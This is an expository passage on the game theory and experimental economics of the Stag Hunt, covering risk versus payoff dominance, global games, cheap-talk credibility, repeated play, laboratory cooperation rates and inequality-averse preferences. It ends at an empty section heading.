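*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) gives an example with two investors. Investing pays θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not, while staying out pays 0. Investing is dominant if θ is above 1, and staying out is dominant if θ is below 0. If θ is between 0 and 1 and both investors know its value, the game has two equilibria. But in the example, each investor sees only θ plus a random error and has no other information about θ.

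An investor who sees a value below 0 stays out. If an investor sees exactly 0, the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is at least a one in two chance that the other stays out. Investing would then pay at most −0.5 on average, so this investor stays out too, as does anyone who sees a value slightly above 0. Both investors can work this out, so the threshold below which everyone stays out rises a little. Repeating the argument raises the threshold until it reaches 0.5, where an even chance that the other invests is just enough for investing to break even. The same reasoning also works downwards from 1, where investing is dominant, and stops at the same point.

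Each investor therefore invests when they see a value above 0.5 and stays out when they see one below it, however small the errors are. The trust threshold in this game is 1 − θ, so this rule selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. If both see values close to 0.4 and the errors are around 0.01, each is almost certain that joint investment would pay about 0.4. They still stay out, because each worries about what the other thinks, and about what the other thinks they think. Morris and Shin point out that players can reach the same choice without this chain of reasoning, by assuming that the other is equally likely to invest or stay out.

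#### Larger groups and other kinds of doubt

Van Damme and Carlsson show that the main ways of measuring risk, which agree for two players, give different results in larger groups. Suppose ten hunters each get 1 if all of them hunt the stag, but anyone who hunts it gets nothing if another hunter doesn't. A hare is worth some amount between 0 and 1. If the hunters make small private errors in judging that amount, they all abandon the stag when a hare is worth more than 0.1. Harsanyi and Selten's method puts the limit at about 0.18. Assuming that each of the other hunters decides by tossing a coin lowers it to about 0.002. Multiplying the hunters' losses gives a limit of 0.5 for a group of any size.

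Whether the hunters cooperate also depends on the kind of doubt they face. In the global game, their estimates are linked because they are all looking at the same forest. A hunter who sees many hares has reason to think that others see them too. Rousseau's story suggests instead that a hare might run past one hunter and tempt him away. If each of the ten hunters has an independent 1% chance of this, the other nine all stay at their posts with a probability of about 91%. Hunting the stag is then still an equilibrium as long as an ordinary hare is worth less than 0.91. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right kind of doubt to assume depends on the situation.

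#### Mistakes over the long run

Other models select the risk-dominant equilibrium without requiring subtle reasoning by the players. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) study populations whose members adjust over time but occasionally change strategy at random. Peyton Young published a similar result the same year.

Suppose 100 farmers keep meeting new neighbours, and digging is the better choice only above a threshold of 80% digging. They usually make the better choice given how many others are digging, but sometimes make a mistake. If everyone stays at home, about 80 must dig by mistake before digging becomes the better choice. If everyone digs, about 20 mistakes are enough to make staying at home better. When each mistake is unlikely, 80 at once are vastly less likely than 20, so in the long run the farmers spend nearly all their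 time at home. If the threshold were 20%, they would spend nearly all their time digging.

"Long enough" can be very long. If each farmer has a 1% chance of making a mistake in any year, the chance that 20 or more do so in the same year is less than one in a billion billion. A village that already digs could keep digging for as long as it exists, so its starting point matters more than the predicted long-run outcome. The result also depends on how people adjust. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that people can settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead when they imitate those who do well.

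Attitudes to risk can change the long-run result too. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the average of an uncertain payoff X with

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)],

where E stands for the average. A positive β gives more weight to good results, and a negative β gives more weight to bad ones. As β approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average. One of their examples is an Assurance game with R at 4, P at 3, T at 2 and S at 0. The threshold is 60% for players who don't mind risk, 89% when β is −1 and 29% when β is 1. It falls to one half when β is about 0.28. With the kind of mistakes described above, large populations with a higher β end up cooperating and those with a lower β end up defecting.

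In the Coordination game, where even the cautious choice is to cooperate, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that large populations settle on cooperation whatever their attitude to risk. The village would need a fine above 4 to turn the fear-heavy dilemma into that game.

### Can players reason their way to the better outcome?

None of this shows that rational players must stay at home. Harsanyi and Selten themselves gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance in 1988, so under their theory players should cooperate in every Stag Hunt. One argument for cooperating uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the players could talk, they would agree on the better equilibrium. Both know this, so they can act on that agreement without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the pair reasons as one person, when the question is why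 each individual should cooperate.

Defenders of *team reasoning* accept that description. They hold that people sometimes ask "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?", choose the best outcome for the group and play their part in it. According to *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020), a team reasoner maximises a measure of the team's welfare that rises with each member's payoff, so the result is always efficient. The paper objects that the idea is too general, because for any efficient outcome one can invent a welfare measure that justifies it. In Chicken, for example, a team could justify either player giving way. The objection is weak in a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome and every such measure ranks it highest.

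It is harder to say what a team reasoner should do when her partner may not be one. If Ana digs for the sake of the team and Ben asks only what is safest for himself, she gets 0. She needs to be at least 80% sure that he is a team reasoner too, so the trust threshold still applies, but now to how he reasons.

*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) defends cooperation using the argument about a partner who thinks exactly as you do. This argument has a similar weakness. It works if the players are certain to reason alike, but the fear in a Stag Hunt comes from their uncertainty about this.

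A middle position is that players think ahead only as far as seems worth the effort. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) reports that a model of this kind can justify cooperation in some games where cooperation isn't risk-dominant. Thinking further ahead can be worthwhile when the better equilibrium has a much higher payoff. In such a model, cooperation can be justified even when the threshold is above one half, although a higher threshold still makes cooperation harder.

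### What does a promise prove?

If the farmers lack trust, the obvious remedy is for them to talk. A promise to dig is worthless in the Prisoner's Dilemma because Ana would gain by breaking it, but in the Stag Hunt she would want to keep it if she thought Ben believed her. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) calls the Stag Hunt promise *self-committing*.

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that this isn't enough. In his game R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0, which gives a threshold of 87.5%. If Ana plans to stay at home, she gets 8 if Ben digs and 7 if he stays at home too, so she wants him to dig. She also wants him to dig if she plans to dig herself. She therefore has a reason to promise to dig whatever she intends to do, so Ben learns nothing from her promise. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the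 players will do".

In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise isn't *self-signalling*, because Ana wants Ben to believe it even when it is false. She wants this because T is greater than P, as it is in every Stag Hunt. In Assurance, P is greater than T, so someone who plans to defect does better if the other defects too. After a fine of 2.5 in the fear-heavy dilemma, for example, Ana would get 2 if both stayed at home but only 1.5 if she tricked Ben into digging. A false promise would leave her 0.5 worse off, so Ben has good reason to believe her promise.

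A fine of 2.5 therefore lets the farmers create the missing trust by talking, even though its threshold of 57% means that digging isn't risk-dominant. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found some support for Aumann in the laboratory, where promises worked much better when T equalled P than when T was higher.

#### Replies to Aumann

Farrell and Rabin take the argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal. One reason is that it matters whether a player decides what to do before or after speaking. In an earlier paper, Farrell found Aumann's argument compelling if the player decides before speaking, since someone who has already decided to stay at home loses nothing by promising to dig. The argument is less clear if Ana promises first, because she must then decide whether to keep her promise. If she is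 confident that Ben believed her, digging brings her 9 and staying at home only 8. Schlag and Vida (2015) formalize a similar distinction, with separate versions of their theory for talk about future plans and talk about past actions.

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, adds that a message that could be self-serving isn't necessarily so. Ana gains from a lie only if Ben believes it, but if she expected him to believe it, she would do better to tell the truth and dig. She would lie only if she thought he might believe her but was less than 87.5% sure. Ben therefore has to judge how credible Ana thinks she is, while she has to judge how credible he finds her. They will keep such promises if both expect people to keep them, and ignore them if both expect people to ignore them. Aumann's argument shows that the promise can't settle which of these they expect, but it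 doesn't show that they must expect the worse one.

It did, however, change Harsanyi's mind. In the 1988 book, he and Selten had already accepted that free communication might not bring players to the better equilibrium, and had made payoff dominance part of their concept of rationality. Charness quotes his later decision to "use only risk dominance as choice criterion". In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, uses those measures to estimate each equilibrium's probability, and selects the most probable one.

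### Repeating the game leaves fear in place

Playing the Prisoner's Dilemma for ten years turned the choice between tit-for-tat and constant defection into a Stag Hunt. The same can happen when nobody knows which year will be the last, and the trust needed depends on how long the players expect to continue. Suppose Ana and Ben face the greed-heavy dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after each year they face it again with probability d. Each chooses between defecting every year and *conditional cooperation*, which here means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. Their expected total payoffs are as follows.

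| | Partner cooperates conditionally | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate conditionally** | 3/(1 − d) | d/(1 − d) |
| **Always defect** | 5 + d/(1 − d) | 1/(1 − d) |

It is an equilibrium for both players to cooperate conditionally when 3/(1 − d) is at least 5 + d/(1 − d). This requires d to be at least 0.5, meaning the players stay together for at least two years on average. It is also an equilibrium for both to always defect, whatever the value of d.

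Fear in the repeated game is 1/(1 − d) minus d/(1 − d), which is always 1, as in a single year. A conditional cooperator who meets a defector loses 1 in the first year and then defects too. A longer relationship doesn't reduce that loss, but it does increase the gain from finding a cooperative partner. The trust threshold is

(1 − d) / (3d − 1).

The threshold is 100% when d is 0.5, 69% when d is 0.55 and 50% when d is 0.6, so cooperation becomes risk-dominant only above 0.6. When d is 0.9, which means ten years on average, the threshold is about 6%, because a farmer can gain so much from a good partner that it is worth risking one year of digging alone to find out whether he has one.

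In the fear-heavy dilemma, cooperation also becomes an equilibrium when d reaches 0.5, because the usual condition depends only on T, R and P. But fear is 2 instead of 1, so cooperation becomes risk-dominant only when d exceeds 0.75. Two pairs of farmers with the same chance of meeting again, and the same minimum d for stable cooperation, may therefore need very different amounts of trust to begin, which the usual condition doesn't show.

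Promises have the same weakness here as in Aumann's game. Farrell and Rabin describe two rival firms. One proposes that both cut output and return to full production if either cheats. If the other firm believes the proposal, the first has a reason to honour it. But even if the first firm planned to cheat, it would still want the other to cut output for a while. They note that the offer would become self-signalling if the punishment were harsh enough to leave a cheat worse off than if neither firm had tried to cooperate.

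Players who meet repeatedly also have many more strategies than the two in the table. The forum essay *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues that they face many good equilibria and may disagree about which to choose. Ana could announce that she will stay at home every third year, and will never dig again if Ben misses a year. With the greed-heavy payoffs, she would average about 3.67 a year and he would average 2. If they are likely enough to keep meeting, Ben would do better to accept than to get 1 a year for ever. But he could make the same demand of her. If both insist, they may both carry out their threats and leave the ditch blocked, even though both wanted to cooperate and neither doubted that the other did.

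## How often do people reach the good outcome in experiments?

Cooperation can fail because players doubt their partners or disagree over how to share the gains. Most experimenters avoid such disagreements by giving both players the same payoffs and changing partners between rounds. Players repeat the same Stag Hunt, so they can learn how others behave, but they have little chance to bargain or take revenge.

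### Stag Hunts without communication

Russell Cooper and three colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 1992. Each player got 1,000 points if both cooperated and 800 for defecting, whatever the partner did. A lone cooperator got nothing. T equals P, so the game is on the border between Stag Hunt and Assurance, and its trust threshold is 80%. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports that in the first 11 of 22 rounds, players cooperated 28% of the time and one pair in ten reached mutual cooperation. In the last 11 rounds, no pair did.

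Results like this suggested that people simply make the risk-dominant choice. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) checked this in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* by pooling data on 970 participants from eight experiments, including Cooper's. The table groups the games by trust threshold, counting games as the same if they differ only in the scale of their payoffs. Round 8 is the last round that all eight experiments reached.

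| Trust threshold | Games | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2 | 90–91% | 96–100% |
| 50% | 1 | 69% | 90% |
| 67–69% | 2 | 73–90% | 53–90% |
| 75% | 3 | 47–60% | 0–56% |
| 80% | 5 | 41–75% | 13–71% |
| 88% | 1 | 52% | 0% |

At least four players in ten cooperated in the first round of every game, even when cooperating was the better choice only if their partner was at least 88% likely to cooperate. As players gained experience, cooperation changed much as the theory of tipping points predicts. It fell in all nine games where the initial share of cooperators was below the threshold. In the other five games, where the initial share was above the threshold, cooperation rose in three, held steady in one and fell in one.

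The threshold is less useful for predicting what a particular group will do. In one game with a threshold of 80%, everyone was cooperating by round 8 in one session, but only a quarter of the players were in another. Researchers who ran only a few games could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Cooper and his colleagues wrote that "coordination failures always occur". In *Playing safe in coordination games* (2003), Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues found that players chose the payoff-dominant strategy "more often than not", but two of their four games had a threshold of only 50%.

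#### The same threshold with different results

The five games in the table below all have a threshold of 80%, so comparing them shows what else affects how often people reach the good outcome. Payoffs are rescaled so that P is 0 and R is 1. The third column shows how much the payoff from defecting depends on the partner, relative to the payoff from cooperating. It is the gap between T and P, the two possible payoffs from defecting, divided by the gap between R and S, the two from cooperating.

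| T | S | Relative variability of defecting | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 41% | 13% |
| −1 | −8 | 0.11 | 53% | 31% |
| 0.63 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 72% | 55% |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.44 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.91 | −0.36 | 0.67 | 75% | 71% |

The first row is Cooper's game. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck used the payoffs in the second, fourth and fifth rows in an experiment published in 2001, with 64 players for each game. The closer defecting came to a guaranteed payoff, the fewer people cooperated. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* tested this idea directly and found that many more players defected when the payoff from defecting became less variable relative to the payoff from cooperating. Raising the gain from making the better choice had no effect as long as the relative variability stayed the same.

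How often the same two people met may also help explain the low figure in Cooper's game. Dal Bó and colleagues note that, at this threshold, cooperation was higher in experiments where a pair could expect to meet more often. Players in the other four games were in groups of eight for 75 rounds, so each pair met about eleven times. The number of meetings therefore can't explain the differences among those four games. But relative variability isn't the whole explanation either, because the pattern doesn't hold at a threshold of 75%. There, 56% cooperated by round 8 in a game where defecting gave a guaranteed payoff, but only 20% did in a game where that payoff varied slightly.

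#### Sixteen games at once

Dal Bó and colleagues compared more payoffs under the same conditions by having 70 students at Brown University play sixteen games, all shown on one screen, in each of 15 rounds. The students had a new partner every round. R was always 90 and P always 60, while T and S varied. The table shows the share who cooperated in the last round, with the trust threshold in brackets.

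| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 85** | 50% (80%) | 21% (86%) | 11% (89%) | 9% (91%) |
| **T = 65** | 84% (44%) | 36% (55%) | 20% (62%) | 10% (67%) |
| **T = 45** | 96% (31%) | 80% (40%) | 40% (47%) | 19% (53%) |
| **T = 25** | 97% (24%) | 96% (32%) | 91% (38%) | 57% (44%) |

The games in the upper two rows are Stag Hunts. Those in the lower two rows are Assurance games, except for the two at the bottom left, which are Coordination games because S is higher than T.

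Cooperation generally rises as the threshold falls, but the loss from cooperating alone seems to matter more to players than the threshold reflects. Two of the games have a threshold of 44%. In one, a lone cooperator gets 20 points less than in mutual defection, and 84% cooperated. In the other, the loss is 50 points, and 57% cooperated. Half the students cooperated in the game with a threshold of 80% and a loss of 20 points, compared with 40% in the game with a threshold of 47% and a loss of 40 points.

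Players' choices in a game also depended on which other games were on the screen. Another 68 students played only the game with T at 65 and S at 20. Cooperation among them rose to a high level, even though it was not risk-dominant. Among students who played all sixteen games, only 20% ended up cooperating in this one. Complexity doesn't seem to be the reason, because adding three more choices to the single game made little difference. In the first round, students cooperated more in a game if the games next to it on the screen had lower thresholds. Predictions based on a game's payoffs alone will therefore sometimes be wrong, most often at middling thresholds.

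### Distrust or dislike of risk?

To separate distrust from dislike of risk, Dal Bó and colleagues had another 70 students play the sixteen games for lottery tickets. Each point gave a player a 1% chance of winning $35. A safe 60 points therefore meant a 60% chance of the prize, while an even chance of 90 or 40 points meant a 65% chance, so even a student who disliked risk had no reason to prefer the safe 60. If dislike of risk had been holding people back, these students should have cooperated more. They behaved almost exactly like those who played for money, and by the last round there was no significant difference in any of the sixteen games. The pooled data from earlier experiments, some of which also used lottery tickets, show no consistent effect of using them either.

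The method works only if people value a chance of a prize in proportion to its probability, as the theory assumes, so that a 90% chance is worth one and a half times as much as a 60% chance. Some people don't, so the result isn't conclusive, but it doesn't support the idea that dislike of risk explains the failures.

Beliefs about partners predict cooperation better. In Duffy and Fehr (2017), *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, students played in groups of ten, with random partners each round, and said how likely they thought others were to cooperate. Eight groups played a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 67%. All eight played it after a Prisoner's Dilemma, and four had also played it before the Prisoner's Dilemma. In six groups, members initially expected 52% to 88% of the others to cooperate, and 78% to 99% of their choices were cooperative. In the other two, members initially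 expected 37% and 12% of the others to cooperate, and only 9% and 11% of their choices, respectively, were cooperative.

This doesn't prove that the expectations caused the choices, since people who plan to cooperate may assume that others will too. High expectations also don't guarantee success. One of the two pessimistic groups began its first Stag Hunt expecting 74% cooperation, but only 24% of the choices that followed were cooperative, and the group never recovered.

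Better evidence of cause comes from a 1996 experiment by Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer, which Charness describes. Each player in a group chose a number, and everyone did better if the group's median was high. Cachon and Camerer then changed the payoffs so that players could profit only if the median was high. The groups moved to better outcomes when everyone knew about the change, but not when each player knew only about their own payoffs. Each player's own payoffs changed in the same way in both cases, so the difference must have come from what players expected others to do.

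Some people also seem more willing than others to cooperate without assurance that others will. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, report that people who cooperate in a Stag Hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. They suggest that these people are less affected by uncertainty about what others will do. A preference for efficiency may also play a part. In a study by Capraro, Rodriguez Lara and Ruiz Martos (2020), people who chose a more efficient division of money over an equal one were more likely to cooperate in the Stag Hunt.

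### Larger groups

Cooperation is harder when everyone in a large group must take part. If a player needs to be 80% sure that everyone else will cooperate, a single partner must be 80% likely to cooperate, but each of 15 partners must be about 98.5% likely to, assuming they decide independently.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested this in 1990 with a game in which each player chooses an effort level. Effort is costly, and the return depends on the lowest effort in the group. Everyone does best if all choose the highest level, but one cautious player can waste the efforts of the rest. In Charness's summary, small groups that stayed together reached the best outcome, while large groups did not. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, players in experiments with this game have strongly tended to settle quickly on the lowest effort.

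Large groups can do better if one player can't spoil the result for everyone. In a 1991 experiment that Duffy and Fehr describe, the same researchers paid players according to how close their numbers were to the group's median. The median stayed where it was in the first round, so a group that started well kept doing well.

### Does talking help?

Two experiments tested Aumann's argument that a promise to cooperate conveys nothing when T is greater than P, and they gave very different answers.

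Clark and colleagues had 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester play ten rounds, each with a new partner. In the sessions with communication, both players announced their intentions by computer before choosing. One game used Cooper's payoffs, where T equals P and Aumann's objection doesn't apply. In the other, R was 1,000, T was 900, P was 700 and S was 0.

| | T equals P | T greater than P |
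|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both cooperate, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Players cooperate after both promise to | Over 96% | Under 50% |

Players promised to cooperate about equally often in the two games, but they broke their promises far more often in the game where T was greater than P. That game also had a higher threshold, 87.5% instead of 80%, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the two games had similar results when players couldn't send messages.

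Charness found that promises increased cooperation even where Aumann's argument applies. His 252 participants in Barcelona played in groups of six for ten rounds. Only one player in each pair sent a message, on paper. R was 90, T was 80, P was 70, and S was 50, 10 or 0. Pairs reached mutual cooperation 86% of the time with messages and 16% without. With messages, the cooperation rate was almost the same across trust thresholds from 67% to 87.5%.

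Charness also checked whether people were just reluctant to break a written promise. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did, so most people were willing to lie when lying earned them more. In the Stag Hunt, people kept their word because they expected their partners to believe them, which made cooperating the better choice.

The results supported Aumann's argument more when senders had to choose their move before writing their message. Farrell had suggested that the order would matter, so Charness had some senders fill in their decision sheets first and told all the participants about this. Mutual cooperation fell to 38%. Of the six groups, two cooperated almost all the time, two soon stopped almost entirely, and two were still divided after ten rounds.

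Charness repeated the Manchester game with his own method, and 84% of pairs reached mutual cooperation, so payoffs don't explain the difference between the Manchester and Barcelona results. He suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that writing may be more credible than a computer message, or that the two groups of students may have had different expectations of each other.

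*Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024) supports the first explanation. In an online experiment, 20% of pairs reached mutual cooperation without messages, 90% when one player sent a message and 51% when both did. A single message gives both players the same plan, and 92% of senders proposed cooperation. When both sent messages, both proposed cooperation only 62% of the time, and players usually cooperated only if both had proposed it. But each version had only about 20 participants, and Cooper found the opposite, with 53% success for one message and 90% for two, so it is still unclear which arrangement works better.

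#### When promises are honest but cooperation still fails

Clark and colleagues also tested an Assurance game, in which promises should be believable. Its threshold was 75%, and a lone cooperator lost nine times as much as each player would gain if both switched from defecting to cooperating. Charness reports that only about half the messages promised cooperation and about 30% of choices were cooperative. A fine that makes promises credible may therefore achieve little if cooperating seems so risky that players don't promise to do it.

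Talk also works less well when only one player gains. In Agranov's second game, mutual cooperation gave the pair the same total as in her first, but one player received the whole gain over mutual defection. Without messages, 2% of pairs reached mutual cooperation; with messages, 27% or 28% did. Players still usually followed a single message, but fewer than half of the senders proposed cooperation. Even those who stood to gain proposed it only 38% of the time.

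#### Learning the payoffs together

In most of these experiments, players knew the payoffs from the start. In *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (Hallers-Haalboom, de Jaegher and colleagues, 2025), 127 pairs of students had to work out the payoffs over 40 rounds with the same partner. Mutual cooperation became more common over time only in the pairs that could communicate.

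A simulation in *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) suggests why the better outcome is hard to discover without talking. Two computer agents start by choosing at random and then repeat whatever has given them high payoffs. They both cooperate in only about one early round in four, so they may settle on defection before discovering the payoff from mutual cooperation. When that payoff was four times the payoff from defecting, agents that learned quickly and made no mistakes ended up cooperating in about half the runs. Agents that learned at a tenth of that speed did so in about 90%, because they kept trying both options for longer. These agents are simple programs, and people who can talk can find the better outcome much more quickly.

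### How much does leaving the Prisoner's Dilemma add?

Duffy and Fehr offer the clearest comparison because they changed only T. They kept R at 20, P at 10 and S at 0, so fear was always 10. After each round, a die roll gave a five in six chance of playing the same game again. For each game, the first-round figures in the table come from groups that started with that game.

| T | Game | Greed | Cooperation in the first round | Average cooperation over all rounds |
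|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 60% | 7–11% |
| 25 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 43% | 5–12% |
| 15 | Stag Hunt | −5 | 75% | 63–68% |
| 10 | Border of Stag Hunt and Assurance | −10 | 87% | 99–100% |

Halving greed within the Prisoner's Dilemma made no significant difference. Removing it raised average cooperation from about one choice in ten to about two in three, and reducing T further brought nearly everyone to cooperate. When groups moved from the dilemma to one of the other games, cooperation jumped from under 10% in the last round of the old game to about 70% or 90%, depending on the game, in the first round of the new one. A history of defection therefore did little lasting harm in most groups. Cooperation collapsed just as quickly when the dilemma returned, even in groups that had been cooperating.

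But leaving the dilemma doesn't always help this much. In the sixteen-game experiment, the Stag Hunt with T at 85 and S at 10, which had a threshold of 91%, ended with 9% cooperation, about the same as in Duffy and Fehr's Prisoner's Dilemmas. The experiments had different designs, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it fits the theory that a fine barely large enough to create a Stag Hunt gives players little reason to risk cooperating.

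Payoffs can also matter when the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma, as Gächter and colleagues and Ahn and colleagues found in one-shot games. Greed may have mattered less in Duffy and Fehr's experiment because their players soon saw how often others defected.

In *Game Harmony as a Predictor of Cooperation in 2 x 2 Games*, Zizzo and Tan (2002) found that simple measures of how far the players' interests agree explained at least two thirds of the variation in average cooperation across Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts, games of Chicken and several others. These measures vary continuously and don't depend on the boundaries between games. So people's behaviour often changes more gradually than the sharp theoretical line between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt would suggest.

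Trust matters in a similar way in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Dal Bó and colleagues describe a 2018 analysis of such games from fifteen articles. When the threshold for choosing conditional cooperation over constant defection was above one half, few players cooperated in the first round, and the threshold's exact value made little difference. Below one half, cooperation rose as the threshold fell. The students who played sixteen Stag Hunts at once showed the same pattern.

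### Students and small stakes

Most of these participants were students playing for modest sums, about $34 on average in the sixteen-game experiment and about £8 in Manchester. Promises also affect people who aren't students. Agranov recruited American adults aged 21 to 65, and one message produced a result close to the one Charness got from students. But cooperation varied so much between sessions of the same game that no single percentage should be applied to farmers or fishing crews. Comparisons within an experiment, where only a payoff or a message changes, are more reliable.

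Higher stakes don't necessarily make people less cooperative. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) examines a television game show, *Friend or Foe*, in which defecting was never worse than cooperating and sometimes better. Almost half the contestants cooperated, whether they were playing for $200 or more than $10,000. However, a contestant whose partner defected got nothing either way, so the show tested whether people would defect to win more, but not whether they would defect to protect themselves against a partner's defection.

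Laboratory evidence is also weakest on fear, because the stakes were small. Lone cooperators in these experiments lost a few dollars of possible winnings and still received a participation fee. The finding that risk attitudes had no effect came from lottery tickets for a $35 prize. A farmer who could lose a year's income by cooperating alone might refuse even with a partner he trusted.

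## Do people act on the payoffs they are given?

People who cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for money may be playing a different game once their own preferences are counted. In *Interpersonal Relations* (1978), the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut called the table of payoffs in a situation the *given matrix* and the table that guides people's choices the *effective matrix*. People turn the first into the second by considering the other person's result, how it compares with their own, and what a choice might lead to later. If Ana feels bad about leaving Ben to dig alone, her effective payoff for doing so is lower than the value of the water and free time she gets.

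The way payoffs are presented can affect what people do. Take a dilemma with T at 18, R at 12, P at 6 and S at 0. An experimenter can describe it as a choice between taking 6 for yourself and giving the other player 12, or as a choice between giving each player 6 and taking 12 for yourself while the other player loses 6. Both descriptions produce the same four payoffs. In experiments Dean Pruitt published in 1967, people cooperated unusually often when they could see that their best results came from the other player's cooperation, as in the first description.

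Experimenters noticed early that players might not act only on the payoffs they were given. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, describes a study from the early 1950s in which players in identical positions often agreed to equal shares. Its four researchers, who included John Nash, advised others to use unequal positions so that no division would look obviously fair. Roth takes them to mean that a wish to be fair can overwhelm the monetary payoffs, so that players are playing a different game from the one the experimenter intended. Fehr and Charness (2024) review the evidence and conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some sort and that purely self-interested people are a minority.

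### When a dilemma in money is already a Stag Hunt

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), offer a simple formula for the effective payoffs of someone who dislikes inequality. With two players, an outcome is worth

own payoff − α × (amount behind the other) − β × (amount ahead of the other).

α measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and β measures how much they dislike being ahead. A player who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 doesn't mind whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is between 0 and 1 and no larger than α.

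Suppose Ana and Ben face the greed-heavy dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If Ben digs, Ana gets 3 by digging too. By staying at home she gets 5 and ends up 5 ahead, which is worth 5 − 5β to her. She therefore prefers to dig if β is above 0.4. In any Prisoner's Dilemma, β must exceed

(T − R) / (T − S).

If Ben stays at home, Ana gets 1 by staying at home too. If she digs, she gets 0 and ends up 5 behind him, which she values at −5α. Aversion to being behind therefore raises her fear from 1 to 1 + 5α. Aversion to being ahead can remove greed, but neither aversion removes fear, so together they can at best turn the dilemma into a game that still requires trust.

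| α | β | Effective T | Effective S | Effective game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.75 | −2.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma | None |
| 0 | 0.6 | 2 | 0 | Stag Hunt | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 | −3 | Stag Hunt | 80% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | −5 | Stag Hunt | 86% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2 | −20 | Stag Hunt | 95% |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both players have a β above 0.4. If only Ana does, the game is the Asymmetric Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. To match the results of bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assume that 40% of people have a β of 0.6, 30% have 0.25 and 30% have 0. Two strangers would then both have a β above 0.4 only 16% of the time. A person with a β of 0.6 who can't tell what kind of partner she has would expect at most a 40% chance of cooperation, and the table shows that she needs at least 50% to cooperate herself. So even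 the 40% of people who would like to return cooperation would defect against a stranger.

Letting one player move first changes this. Suppose Ana cares only about her own payoff and digs before Ben decides. If he belongs to the 40%, he digs too and she gets 3. Otherwise she gets 0. Her average is 1.2, compared with 1 if she stays at home and he does the same. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose simultaneously. The money was the same in both, but a partner who had seen the first player cooperate no longer risked cooperating alone.

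#### How strong are these aversions?

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. The average α was 0.467 and the average β was 0.331, with a 95% probability that the true average β lies between 0.266 and 0.396. With the greed-heavy payoffs, greed disappears when β reaches 0.400, so the average person would still be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though only narrowly. Correcting for possible publication bias raised the average β to 0.400.

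In the fear-heavy dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, β needs to exceed only 0.25 for the game to become a Stag Hunt. The average person would already be playing one, but would need to be about 92% sure that their partner would cooperate before cooperating themselves. A fine meant to remove greed would then not address the main obstacle.

The estimates behind these averages varied widely between studies and between individuals. Around 40% of the estimates of α were zero or negative. In studies that measured both aversions, being behind mattered more than being ahead only about 40% of the time, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption.

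This variety helps explain why cooperation changes gradually within the Prisoner's Dilemma. When R rises, a person needs a lower β to cooperate, so more people do. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had each participant play one of four one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas that differed only in R. Cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as R increased. Participants also expected more cooperation when R was higher, so the higher reward may have worked partly by increasing trust.

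#### Asking people to rank the outcomes

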